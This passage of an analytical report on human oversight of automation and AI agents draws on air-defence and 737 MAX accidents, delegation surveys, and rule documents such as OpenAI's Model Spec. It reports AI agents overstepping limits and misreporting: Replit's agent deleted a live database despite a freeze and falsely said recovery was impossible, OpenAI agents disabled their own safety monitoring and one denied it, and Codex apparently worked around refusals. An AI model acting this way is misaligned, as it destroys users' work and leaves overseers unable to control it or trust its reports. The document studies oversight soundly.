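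The captain and his senior officers watched those screens, which could not show altitude as it changed. Operators had to read it from a small display at their own consoles. In the last minute, one of them repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. He may have misread the display, or others may have mistaken the falling distance he read out for altitude. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, later explaining, "I had no reason to doubt them."

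Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time fighting Iranian gunboats. He had planned to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he let it come closer. One officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. His superior, on another ship, had also agreed to the engagement on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first. But the superior had no usable live data, so he could not check the identification. A second approver adds little protection if all their information comes from the first.

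Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Medical advisers suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens.

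The officers who reviewed his findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Showing the altitude on the large screens would have corrected a serious error, but it might not have changed the decision.

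In this case, the correct information was available but not used. A coding agent can cause the same problem if it records in its log that the outside mail company will store customers' addresses, but mentions only the delivery time when it asks the developer for approval. The address storage could change the developer's decision, so it belongs in the approval request.

### Patriot crews who could say no

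Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three weaknesses. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And the system operated largely automatically, while its operators had been trained to trust its software.

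Unlike Aegis, Patriot itself produced false information. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and it fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, hitting the F-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains why the crews were badly placed to catch such errors.

Patriot needs the crew's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode also gives people few chances to influence the system's decisions. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated in more crowded skies, where misidentification was much more likely.

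After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look at targets before the system fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired an interceptor, which searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18.

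The officer had the authority to decide whether to shoot, but the system fired without anyone deciding that it should. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He says "positive human control" was required but nobody had clearly defined it, and people thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

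This case does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of failure. The system did not have the aircraft's true identity, so nobody withheld or overlooked it. People had information about the system's own settings but failed to use it. Users of coding agents face the same risk when approval prompts show a command but not its effect.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley agrees that operators need a real role, but he shares Bainbridge's doubts about people as monitors and warns that operators would be too slow in a mass missile attack. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn from experience when to doubt the system. The Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen training much. When Hawley wrote in 2017, similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed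 from the script.

### The function missing from the manual

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. Boeing had given this model larger engines and added a function called MCAS to deal with their effect on stability. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

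MCAS took its information from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, published the flight recorder's data in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). At one point on the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees nose up and the right one read 3 degrees nose down. The aircraft therefore had evidence that a sensor was faulty, but MCAS used only the left one.

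The pilots received many warnings but no explanation that connected them. Their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. The first officer was still working through it while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain raised it again. After more than five minutes, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The published timeline includes no explanation from the captain of the corrections he had been making. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter. The aircraft crashed about a minute later, while he was pulling on the controls with more than 90 pounds of force.

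The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quotes the investigators' finding that the flight manual and crew training did not include information about MCAS. The Independent quotes their conclusion that this made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedures. The pilots were free to decide throughout and could have cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, but they had to work out amid conflicting alarms that they needed to use them.

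The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, recounts that the same aircraft had the same fault on a flight to Jakarta the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain then recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next crew therefore knew about neither MCAS nor the action that had worked against it. A coding agent's final summary can fail in the same way if it lists every error message but leaves out the workaround.

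The first crew also had a third person who was free to think while the other two flew, so the comparison does not prove that knowledge alone made the difference. The investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and weak government oversight. It also found that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from regulators, airlines and pilots, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

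Missing information is a weaker explanation for the second crash, because Boeing and the US regulator had by then sent airlines emergency instructions, which the Indonesian report reproduces. But having written instructions does not guarantee that a crew can carry them out in a few minutes of confusion. The House committee notes that the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator.

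Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only when both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading and never pushes harder than a pilot can override with the control column. It also updated its manuals and training. Pilots needed to know about MCAS, but most of these changes make it less likely to go wrong and easier to overrule. Similarly, a developer needs both a warning that an agent may reroute the mail and a working way to stop it.

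### The freeze that existed only as an instruction

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application and posting about the experience online. He had told the agent to freeze the code and make no changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

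Lemkin had not delegated the decision to delete the data, and the agent acted against his instruction. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that restoring the earlier version would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

The agent exceeded its authority by deleting the data. Its false report that the data could not be recovered could have done further harm by hiding a choice from Lemkin. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could restore. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether the mistake can be undone, so people need a way to check without relying on the agent.

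When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this does not establish what caused the deletion. No independent investigator examined the case. The account comes from Lemkin's posts and from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a plan-only mode. Both are sensible remedies because they do not rely on the agent to interpret an instruction correctly. Lemkin's freeze was a constraint in the sense used in decision models, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. A developer who forbids an agent to send addresses outside the company has the same problem unless the agent also lacks the means to send them.

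### Routine instructions taken as permission

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had gone beyond what anyone intended. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so.

The agents had instructions to do ordinary work. Whether to change the monitoring was a separate decision for the company, and the agents never raised it with anyone. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working on its task after it should stop, but also said that it had no satisfying explanation.

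As with the order to ready the Patriot launchers, an instruction had an effect that the person giving it did not intend. Anyone who knew Patriot's mode could have predicted that it would fire, because it followed a fixed rule. But OpenAI's agents interpreted their instructions, so knowing their settings might not have been enough to predict the result. An agent can reduce this risk by treating permission for a task as covering only the steps the task normally involves, and by asking before it does anything that would reduce people's ability to supervise it. Written rules on scope and reporting address the same problem.

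The false denial also shows a limit of reporting requirements. An agent that has exceeded its authority may leave that out of its report, or deny it when asked. Checking whether it kept to its limits requires a record that the agent does not write and cannot change. The company's account is first-hand but not independent, and two cases are too few to establish how common the behaviour is.

### How often the same arrangement works

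Investigators start from a disaster, so they learn little about the days when the same people and machines did well. Figures from the Defense Science Board give some idea of how much they miss. During the 30 days of fighting the Board examined, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units. The Board estimated that Patriot had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could cause an accident.

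Patriot's friendly-fire rate looks very different per flight than per engagement. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five hit the wrong target. The first figure suggests that Patriot rarely threatened its own side, while the second suggests that people should have questioned it almost every time it was about to fire. Both figures are based on only two accidents, so neither reliably estimates the risk in another war.

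The deletion by Replit's agent proves that an instruction alone can fail to stop an agent from making changes. There is no public count of how often the agent complied when users asked it to freeze changes, so developers can't tell whether it fails once in a hundred freezes or once in a million. That rate would affect how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent a failure. Estimating it would require records of uneventful sessions as well, such as those Anthropic holds for Claude Code.

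Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how clear the warning signs were beforehand. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. Crist similarly pointed out that a quick look at a display would have exposed the error on the Vincennes. Crowe replied, in effect, that nobody in a battle can check every report, and that it becomes clear only afterwards which one needed checking.

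Hawley's analysis is less open to this objection than most, because he described the dangers of relying on automated air defence in a 1992 working paper, 11 years before the shootings. Even so, he claims only that researchers can predict the kinds of error that will occur, and says they are very poor at predicting when errors will occur or how many there will be.

Memory can also change to fit the outcome. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, and the ship's report gave that figure. According to the recordings, the airliner was more than 5,000 feet higher. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling. Without the recordings, investigators might have concluded that the airliner had descended towards the ship.

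Investigators also have to decide how far back to look. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that includes the Vincennes and Patriot cases, describes how the US Navy at first blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a fatal collision in 2017. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Where investigators stop determines whether they recommend better training for the crew or a different software design. Both recommendations may be right, but an accident report alone rarely shows which change would prevent more accidents.

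A remedy for one accident can contribute to the next. After Iraq mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark, in 1987, the US revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for an attack before defending their ships. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. In Iraq, commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby after the Tornado incident, which meant that an order to make them ready had the effect of an order to fire. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. No more missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against one.

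## Surveys and interviews about control over agents

Jason Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing without his permission. Designers can protect decisions like that only if they know which ones people consider theirs to make, and researchers have run several surveys to find out. Many respondents would hand over a good deal of work but keep certain decisions. Their answers are better evidence of what they want than of what they do when an agent asks for permission.

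### The Human Agency Scale

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about computer-based tasks from their own jobs (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). They first asked workers how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The average answer was favourable for 46% of the 844 tasks, most often because automation would free time for more valuable work.

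They also asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively. The five possible answers make up the Human Agency Scale. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Meaning | Example with the shop's receipts |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone | The agent moves the receipts to a new mail service unaided |
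| H2 | The agent needs a little human input | The developer answers one question about the firewall |
| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They design the new system together |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | The developer supplies the design, and the agent builds it |
| H5 | The agent cannot work without continuous human involvement | The developer directs every change |

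Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often wanted equal partnership. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues interpret the difference as workers wanting more human agency than the technology requires. But the question was about how much collaboration a task needs, so a worker who chose H4 may have thought the AI was less capable than the experts did. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and everyone was judging the agents of early 2025, which could do far less than current ones.

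The scale also measures involvement rather than authority. The developer at H2 answers only one question, about customers' addresses, but that answer is the most important decision in the task. Someone at H5 could spend all day giving an agent information without making any decisions.

### Separating the work from the decision

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey published in November 2026, comes closer to separating the two. Its 289 participants were American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health. The researchers distinguish four aspects of delegation.

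| Aspect | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution: how much of the task the AI does | How much of the task people would want it to do | "A lot" or all of it in 41% of answers, none in 16% |
| Collaboration: how closely people stay involved | How much collaboration the task would need | Average of 3.24 out of 5 |
| Leadership: how far the AI directs the work | How much people would want the AI to lead in a human-AI team | Average of 2.65 out of 5 |
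| Authority: who makes the consequential decisions | No direct question, only what people wrote in their own words | 8.8% of usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say |

People who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it, after the researchers controlled for their other answers. People who were happier for the AI to lead wanted it to do more. Someone can therefore want an agent to do nearly all of a task and still expect to be closely involved. One participant wanted help with a health condition to run "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but not confirm one without approval.

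The researchers describe this arrangement as a recurring preference, but 8.8% is weak evidence that most people want it. The figure is probably too low, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and didn't prompt people to mention approval. People who wanted no AI never saw the question. The researchers did not ask people directly who should have the final say, which would have settled this.

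In personal finance, 17% of answers gave the AI the entire task and 19% gave it none, so any single default would suit a sizeable group badly. Some of that split reflects differences between tasks, since one person might have judged cancelling subscriptions and another analysing accounts. In mental health, 32% of answers gave the AI none of the task, compared with 10% in travel.

Someone can also want to keep a task for reasons that have little to do with control. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. In Shao and colleagues' survey, workers favoured automating only 17% of the tasks in arts, design and media. One of them welcomed help with tedious work but added, "No content creation". This person wants to do the creating, so a right to approve the agent's drafts would not be enough.

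### Which decisions people want to confirm

The strongest figures in favour of human authority come from business software. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), a study from the software company SAP published in July, reports that 95% of participants said a human must always confirm before an agent takes a critical business decision. 86% wanted a human to keep ultimate authority, with the ability to intervene, override the agent or switch it off.

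The percentages come from a paper questionnaire that 22 people completed at a workshop, so 95% means all but one person and 86% means all but about three. The participants were mainly developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists, and the researchers acknowledge that participants chose to attend. The result is good evidence that the wish is common among people like these, but the percentages would be misleading as estimates for office workers in general.

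The word "critical" also makes agreement easy. The examples people gave in 12 follow-up interviews were spending above a set limit, choices with long-term effects such as selecting a supplier, and anything that affects employees or business results. By that standard, using the outside mail company in the receipts case probably counts as critical, because the company would be a new supplier. A developer who thinks of it as a technical workaround might not consider it critical, and the agent might not either. Interviewees described control as starting and guiding the work, and they did not want to approve every step.

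Only 40% required that a human always remain accountable for an agent's decisions and actions. Some people may therefore want the power to overrule an agent without always being accountable for what it does, although others may have taken accountability for granted.

In a companion paper, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), 107 people chose between pairs of screens instead of rating principles. The screens showed an agent helping a logistics employee load trucks. Showing the agent's status, next steps, reasoning and data sources made people 38 percentage points more likely to choose a screen than showing a plain loading indicator did. A warning about low-confidence recommendations added 22 points. A button to pause or stop the agent added only 5 points, too small an effect to distinguish reliably from chance.

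The choice experiment may understate how much people care about stopping an agent, because participants compared pictures in which nothing went wrong, and a detailed panel is more noticeable than one more button. When the workshop participants ranked eight principles, they put human control first and transparency fifth, a contrast that shows how much the method matters. A company that relied on the choice experiment might spend its effort on the display and neglect the stop button, which people would notice was missing only in an emergency.

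### Permissions, undoing and records

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98% more likely to grant |
| Work in an isolated environment | 82% more likely to grant |
| Deleting files | 69% less likely to grant, 23% would never grant |
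| An action that does not fit the task | 67% less likely to grant |
| Full administrator rights | 56% would never grant |
| Access to sensitive data | 62% would never grant |

Most of these answers make sense if people are considering what they could undo. Reading a file changes nothing, and a mistake in an isolated environment stays there. One interviewee questions any request to delete something, prefers to delete things personally, and keeps backups to recover from mistakes. The researchers suggest that a permission request should state whether and how the action can be undone, since deleting a file that has a backup is very different from deleting the only copy. Sensitive data is an exception for the same reason, because an address can't be taken back once an outside company has read it.

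Practitioners differ in how closely they watch agents. On a question that allowed several answers, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent as it works, 52% check the result afterwards, 51% set limits in advance and 40% let it run with little monitoring. About a fifth approve the agent's requests by default, while a similar share want it to ask every time.

People who check an agent's work afterwards need to find out what happened. In the survey, 58% wanted a lasting record, such as an audit log, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a visual map of every folder the agent had visited and what it had looked at in each. The demand is understandable, since 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, and a record would let a developer check. A record is less likely to alert developers to a problem, because 42% said they sometimes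 cut short or skip the agent's displayed reasoning when they are tired, rushed or overloaded.

Refusing an agent's request does not always settle what the agent may do. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, a developer who rejects the outside mail company may need to say whether they object to that company or to sending addresses outside the shop at all.

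### From stated wishes to conduct

Of the same practitioners, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people tend to understate. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything". These answers are consistent with records from Claude Code, whose users accepted more than 90% of requests.

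In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared what people said they wanted from an assistant with what they did when supervising one. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, first said how they would want an assistant to handle eight example actions. They then supervised a simulated day of 18 actions covering e-mail, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

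Participants in one group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Set rules in advance |
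|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked in the end | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This kept the decision with them, and they mostly said yes when the assistant asked. The clearest case is private information. Every action involving it went beyond the user's request, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read private messages.

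People can approve a request and still want to be asked. Nobody had requested the assistant's call to the airport, but almost everyone approved it, and a participant may have been glad to have it made. Yan also cannot explain why the group with rules approved more. Its members saw only the requests that their own rules had sent back to them, and having set some rules may have made them feel protected. No real money or messages were at stake, so a careless approval had no real consequences. Even so, the people who had stated their wishes most explicitly ended up with the least protection, and they felt no less in control than the others. Participants in the Lego workshop, who preferred to let the robot assign the jobs, were similarly content with an arrangement that left them less informed.

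*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI, and that people often misjudged which method worked better. But an agent that learns only from choices can miss preferences that those choices didn't involve. For example, a developer's approval of 40 harmless commands gives the agent almost no information about whether customers' addresses may leave the company.

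### What an answer can settle

Surveys are the right way to find out which decisions people consider their own. If developers say that they should decide who receives customers' data, that is a reason for an agent to ask them even if it could predict their answer, because an accurate prediction would not show that they are mistaken about wanting the choice.

Surveys and interviews cannot show that decisions improve when agents ask humans. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues which found that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves outcomes. A survey about imagined agents also cannot show what happens when people work with real ones. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) raises this point about research on workers' preferences, including workshops in which 54 knowledge workers expected AI to do menial work under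 human review. That expectation does not show whether anyone would have the time or knowledge to review the work.

A company could ask the same people both questions. The online shop might have its developers list the decisions they want to keep, and tell them it will occasionally test the arrangement. Some weeks later, the agent could include an outside mail company in an otherwise routine request, using a copy of the system where no real addresses are at risk. The shop could then count how many of the developers who had listed that decision noticed they were making it.

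## Written rules for agents and their designers

A single software shop can ask its developers which decisions they want to keep, but regulators, armed forces and AI companies have to write rules for people they will never meet. Those rules cover what an agent must tell people, when it must wait for them and how they can stop it.

### The FAA's human factors standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its Human Factors Design Standard in 2003 and has since revised it. Its automation chapter turns several of Billings's principles into requirements. An automated system must keep the user in command. It must also give the user an active and meaningful part in the operation, even while it is running automatically. Like Billings, the FAA gives as its reasons that the user is responsible for the result and that automation fails.

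At a minimum, the system should tell users its operating mode, its intent, what it is doing and what it has produced. It should also report its own failures and let people do the task by hand and override the system. The standard covers equipment the FAA buys, such as air traffic control systems, so it doesn't bind the makers of coding agents. An agent that switched to the outside mail company without telling anyone would fall well short of the standard.

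Experiments mostly support the duty to inform. The students in Mercado's experiment rejected more of the agent's bad plans when they saw its reasons and what it was unsure about. But participants in the convoy experiment accepted more bad recommendations when they saw the age of a report as well as the reasons. Transparency also didn't help nuclear crews when an agent was running procedures. The FAA asks for enough information rather than as much as possible, which fits these results, but designers still have to work out how much is enough.

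The evidence for giving people an active role is a little stronger. In Endsley and Kiris's navigation task and in Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic simulation, people who had kept making decisions coped better after the automation failed. The main evidence against it is Jamieson and Skraaning's study, in which nuclear crews had better situation awareness with more automation, but the automation never failed.

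### Five documents compared

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution does the same for Claude. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

| | What people must know | When the agent must wait | How people can stop it |
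|---|---|---|---|
| FAA standard | The system's mode, intent, activity, output and failures | No general rule, but the user stays in command | Manual override |
| Model Spec (October 2025 text) | The agent's assumptions and side effects, and any need to exceed the agreed scope | Before exceeding the scope, at agreed points, and once a timer runs out | A request to stop work, which also binds sub-agents |
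| Claude's constitution | Relevant information by default, and concerns about a decision | When judgement favours it, especially before destructive actions | Claude must not resist correction or shutdown |
| AI Act, Article 14 | What the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output | No general rule, but two people must confirm certain biometric matches | A stop button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state |
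| Directive 3000.09 | The system's status, in a form trained operators can readily understand | When it cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits on time and area, unless it ends the attack | Clear procedures for switching functions off |

The FAA, the EU and the Defense Department write rules for the people who build, buy or use a system. OpenAI and Anthropic also write rules for the model, which they train to follow them. In the receipts task, a rule for designers could require a working stop button, but only a rule for the agent could make it raise the issue of customers' addresses.

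### What an agreed scope contains

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares an agent to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work. The latest version of the Spec appeared on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, though a few changes affect agents.

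The rules on scope were already detailed a year earlier. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) placed them at the "root" level, so neither users nor companies building on its models could override them. The agent and the user had to share an understanding of which smaller goals the agent could pursue, when it had to pause, and which side effects were acceptable, such as money spent or data used. Where necessary, this included how to trade one side effect against another.

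A product's design can set the scope. If a developer turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks the agent to fix a memory fault, the agent can edit the code without asking again. For a more complicated task, the agent proposes a scope and the user corrects it. OpenAI wanted scopes to give the agent as little access as the task allowed and to resolve the most important uncertainties about what the user wants. It also suggested recording scopes in a partly structured form, with fields such as permitted tools, cutoff time and maximum cost, so software could check whether the agent stayed within them.

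The Spec's main example is a business trip. A user wants to be in London from March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, flights from San Francisco and ground transport, and tells the agent to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account. The agent doesn't book anything yet. It first proposes the following terms:

- flights that reach London on March 15 and return on March 18, non-stop by assumption
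- three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf
- airport transfers and local transport
- a total budget of $4,000
- the saved travel account for every booking
- all reservations complete within 24 hours

It then asks for corrections, and whether it should start booking if it finds an itinerary that fits.

The question is useful even though the user had already told the agent to go ahead, because the user never mentioned a budget. The list also shows the user how the agent has read the dates. Flights from San Francisco usually reach London the next day, so arriving on March 15 means leaving on March 14. A user who has a meeting on March 14 can object before the agent buys a ticket. One message covers several possible misunderstandings, and the user can answer it in under a minute.

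The agent's list still omits whether the tickets must be refundable and what to do if every non-stop flight would break the budget. The agent could reasonably treat the non-stop flight as a preference and the $4,000 as a limit, but a user with a bad back might see it the other way round.

A scope for the receipts task would have the same weakness. If the developer had agreed to a $50 budget, a Friday deadline and the use of any mail tool, the scope would have allowed the agent to use the outside mail company, although the developer never thought about customers' addresses. A scope that named the central mail service would have made the agent stop at step five. Because the developer has to write the scope before anyone knows about the firewall, limits on who may receive data are more useful than a list of approved steps.

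No experiment described so far compares agents that work under a negotiated scope with agents that don't. In Claude Code's records, users rejected plans far more often than permission requests. This is some indirect evidence for negotiating scope, though a plan also contains more to object to.

### Asking before exceeding the scope

Suppose the only suitable trip to London costs $4,300. Under the 2025 text, the agent still had to ask, even if the meetings were obviously worth the extra $300 and the user had approved such overruns before. OpenAI wrote that "no exceptions apply", even when going beyond the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent also had to ask when a broader scope would substantially improve the result, so it couldn't keep quiet about a better option just because it wasn't allowed to take it.

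This rule is a constraint in the sense used in decision models, so it still holds when the agent is confident but wrong about the user's interests. Replit's agent deleted a database, which shows the harm an agent can do by acting without permission. A written rule might not have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin had already given the agent an explicit instruction.

Asking may also protect people less than they expect. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they set rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions. A duty to ask leaves the decision with the person, but the person also has to recognise that the request goes beyond the original task. An agent could help by stating which limit the action would exceed and what it would do if refused.

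OpenAI also warned that too narrow a scope produces confirmations for trivial actions, which "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Field evidence partly supports this warning, since people testing Claude Code refused a planted dangerous command less often after many approval prompts.

However, asking fewer questions may not be enough to restore people's attention. Most of those testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Yan's participants who set rules saw fewer requests than those who had to approve each action, but they were less likely to refuse an action they hadn't asked for. Avoiding needless questions saves people time, but there is still no evidence that they read the remaining ones more carefully.

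Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer. When it expired, the agent had to stop acting until the user confirmed a new scope. An agent whose user didn't respond would therefore eventually lose its permission to act, whereas Friday, the Electric Elves' office agent, gained permission when its user didn't respond.

No study described so far has tested such timers, and OpenAI left their length open. A short timer could interrupt an overnight task, and a month-long timer would protect hardly anyone. A 24-hour timer could also stop the London agent after it has bought the flights but before it has found a hotel, leaving the user with half a trip. The agent reduces this risk by looking for an itinerary that fits before it books anything.

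OpenAI listed activities that an agent could never undertake without explicit authorisation, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating sub-agents. Creating sub-agents looks out of place beside hacking now that many developers run several agents at once. The more lasting part of the rule is that a sub-agent must work under the same scope as the agent that created it, including any later order to stop. Otherwise an agent that may not send customers' addresses outside the company could hand the job to one that may. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version addresses this more directly, with a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating work or acting indirectly. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* couldn't tell whether Codex had done this after several refusals.

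### Side effects and ways back

An agent's scope may allow an action without specifying how carefully to carry it out. OpenAI therefore also required agents to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. Side effects include sending e-mail, deleting files, spending money and gaining access to more systems. Looking up a web page can also count if the request contains private data.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asking about a tax credit gives the agent their income and social security number. The agent finds a page that recommends putting both into a web address for an instant check. The agent should look for a more trustworthy source, because opening that address would send the number to whoever runs the site. The same reasoning applies to the outside mail company, even if the developer has allowed the agent to use mail tools.

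In another example, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional e-mail. The agent offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the messages instead of deleting them, so the user can recover any it misjudged. OpenAI preferred actions that the agent itself can undo over those that the user would have to repair.

When an irreversible step is unavoidable, the agent should prepare for failure. OpenAI suggested backing up the current state, trying the steps in a dry run, and recording what the agent did and how to undo it. The receipts agent might send ten test receipts to the developer's address before it contacts a customer. That test would reveal a broken layout, but the outside company would still receive real addresses once the agent went live. Backups and dry runs do little to limit the harm of disclosing data, so a person should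 decide whether to share it before the agent does.

One reason for agents to prefer reversible steps is that a report helps most when someone can still correct the mistake. Most practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* were also more willing to grant requests for work in an isolated environment. The Replit case supports keeping earlier versions, because Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had told him he couldn't.

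In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but reported an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference given what users could already allow. That is plausible for a developer who knowingly tells an agent to skip the backups on a test project, but the change is more worrying for someone who writes "just get it done" without realising which precautions they may be waiving. OpenAI kept one related rule at root level, which requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

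### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI organised the new version of its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

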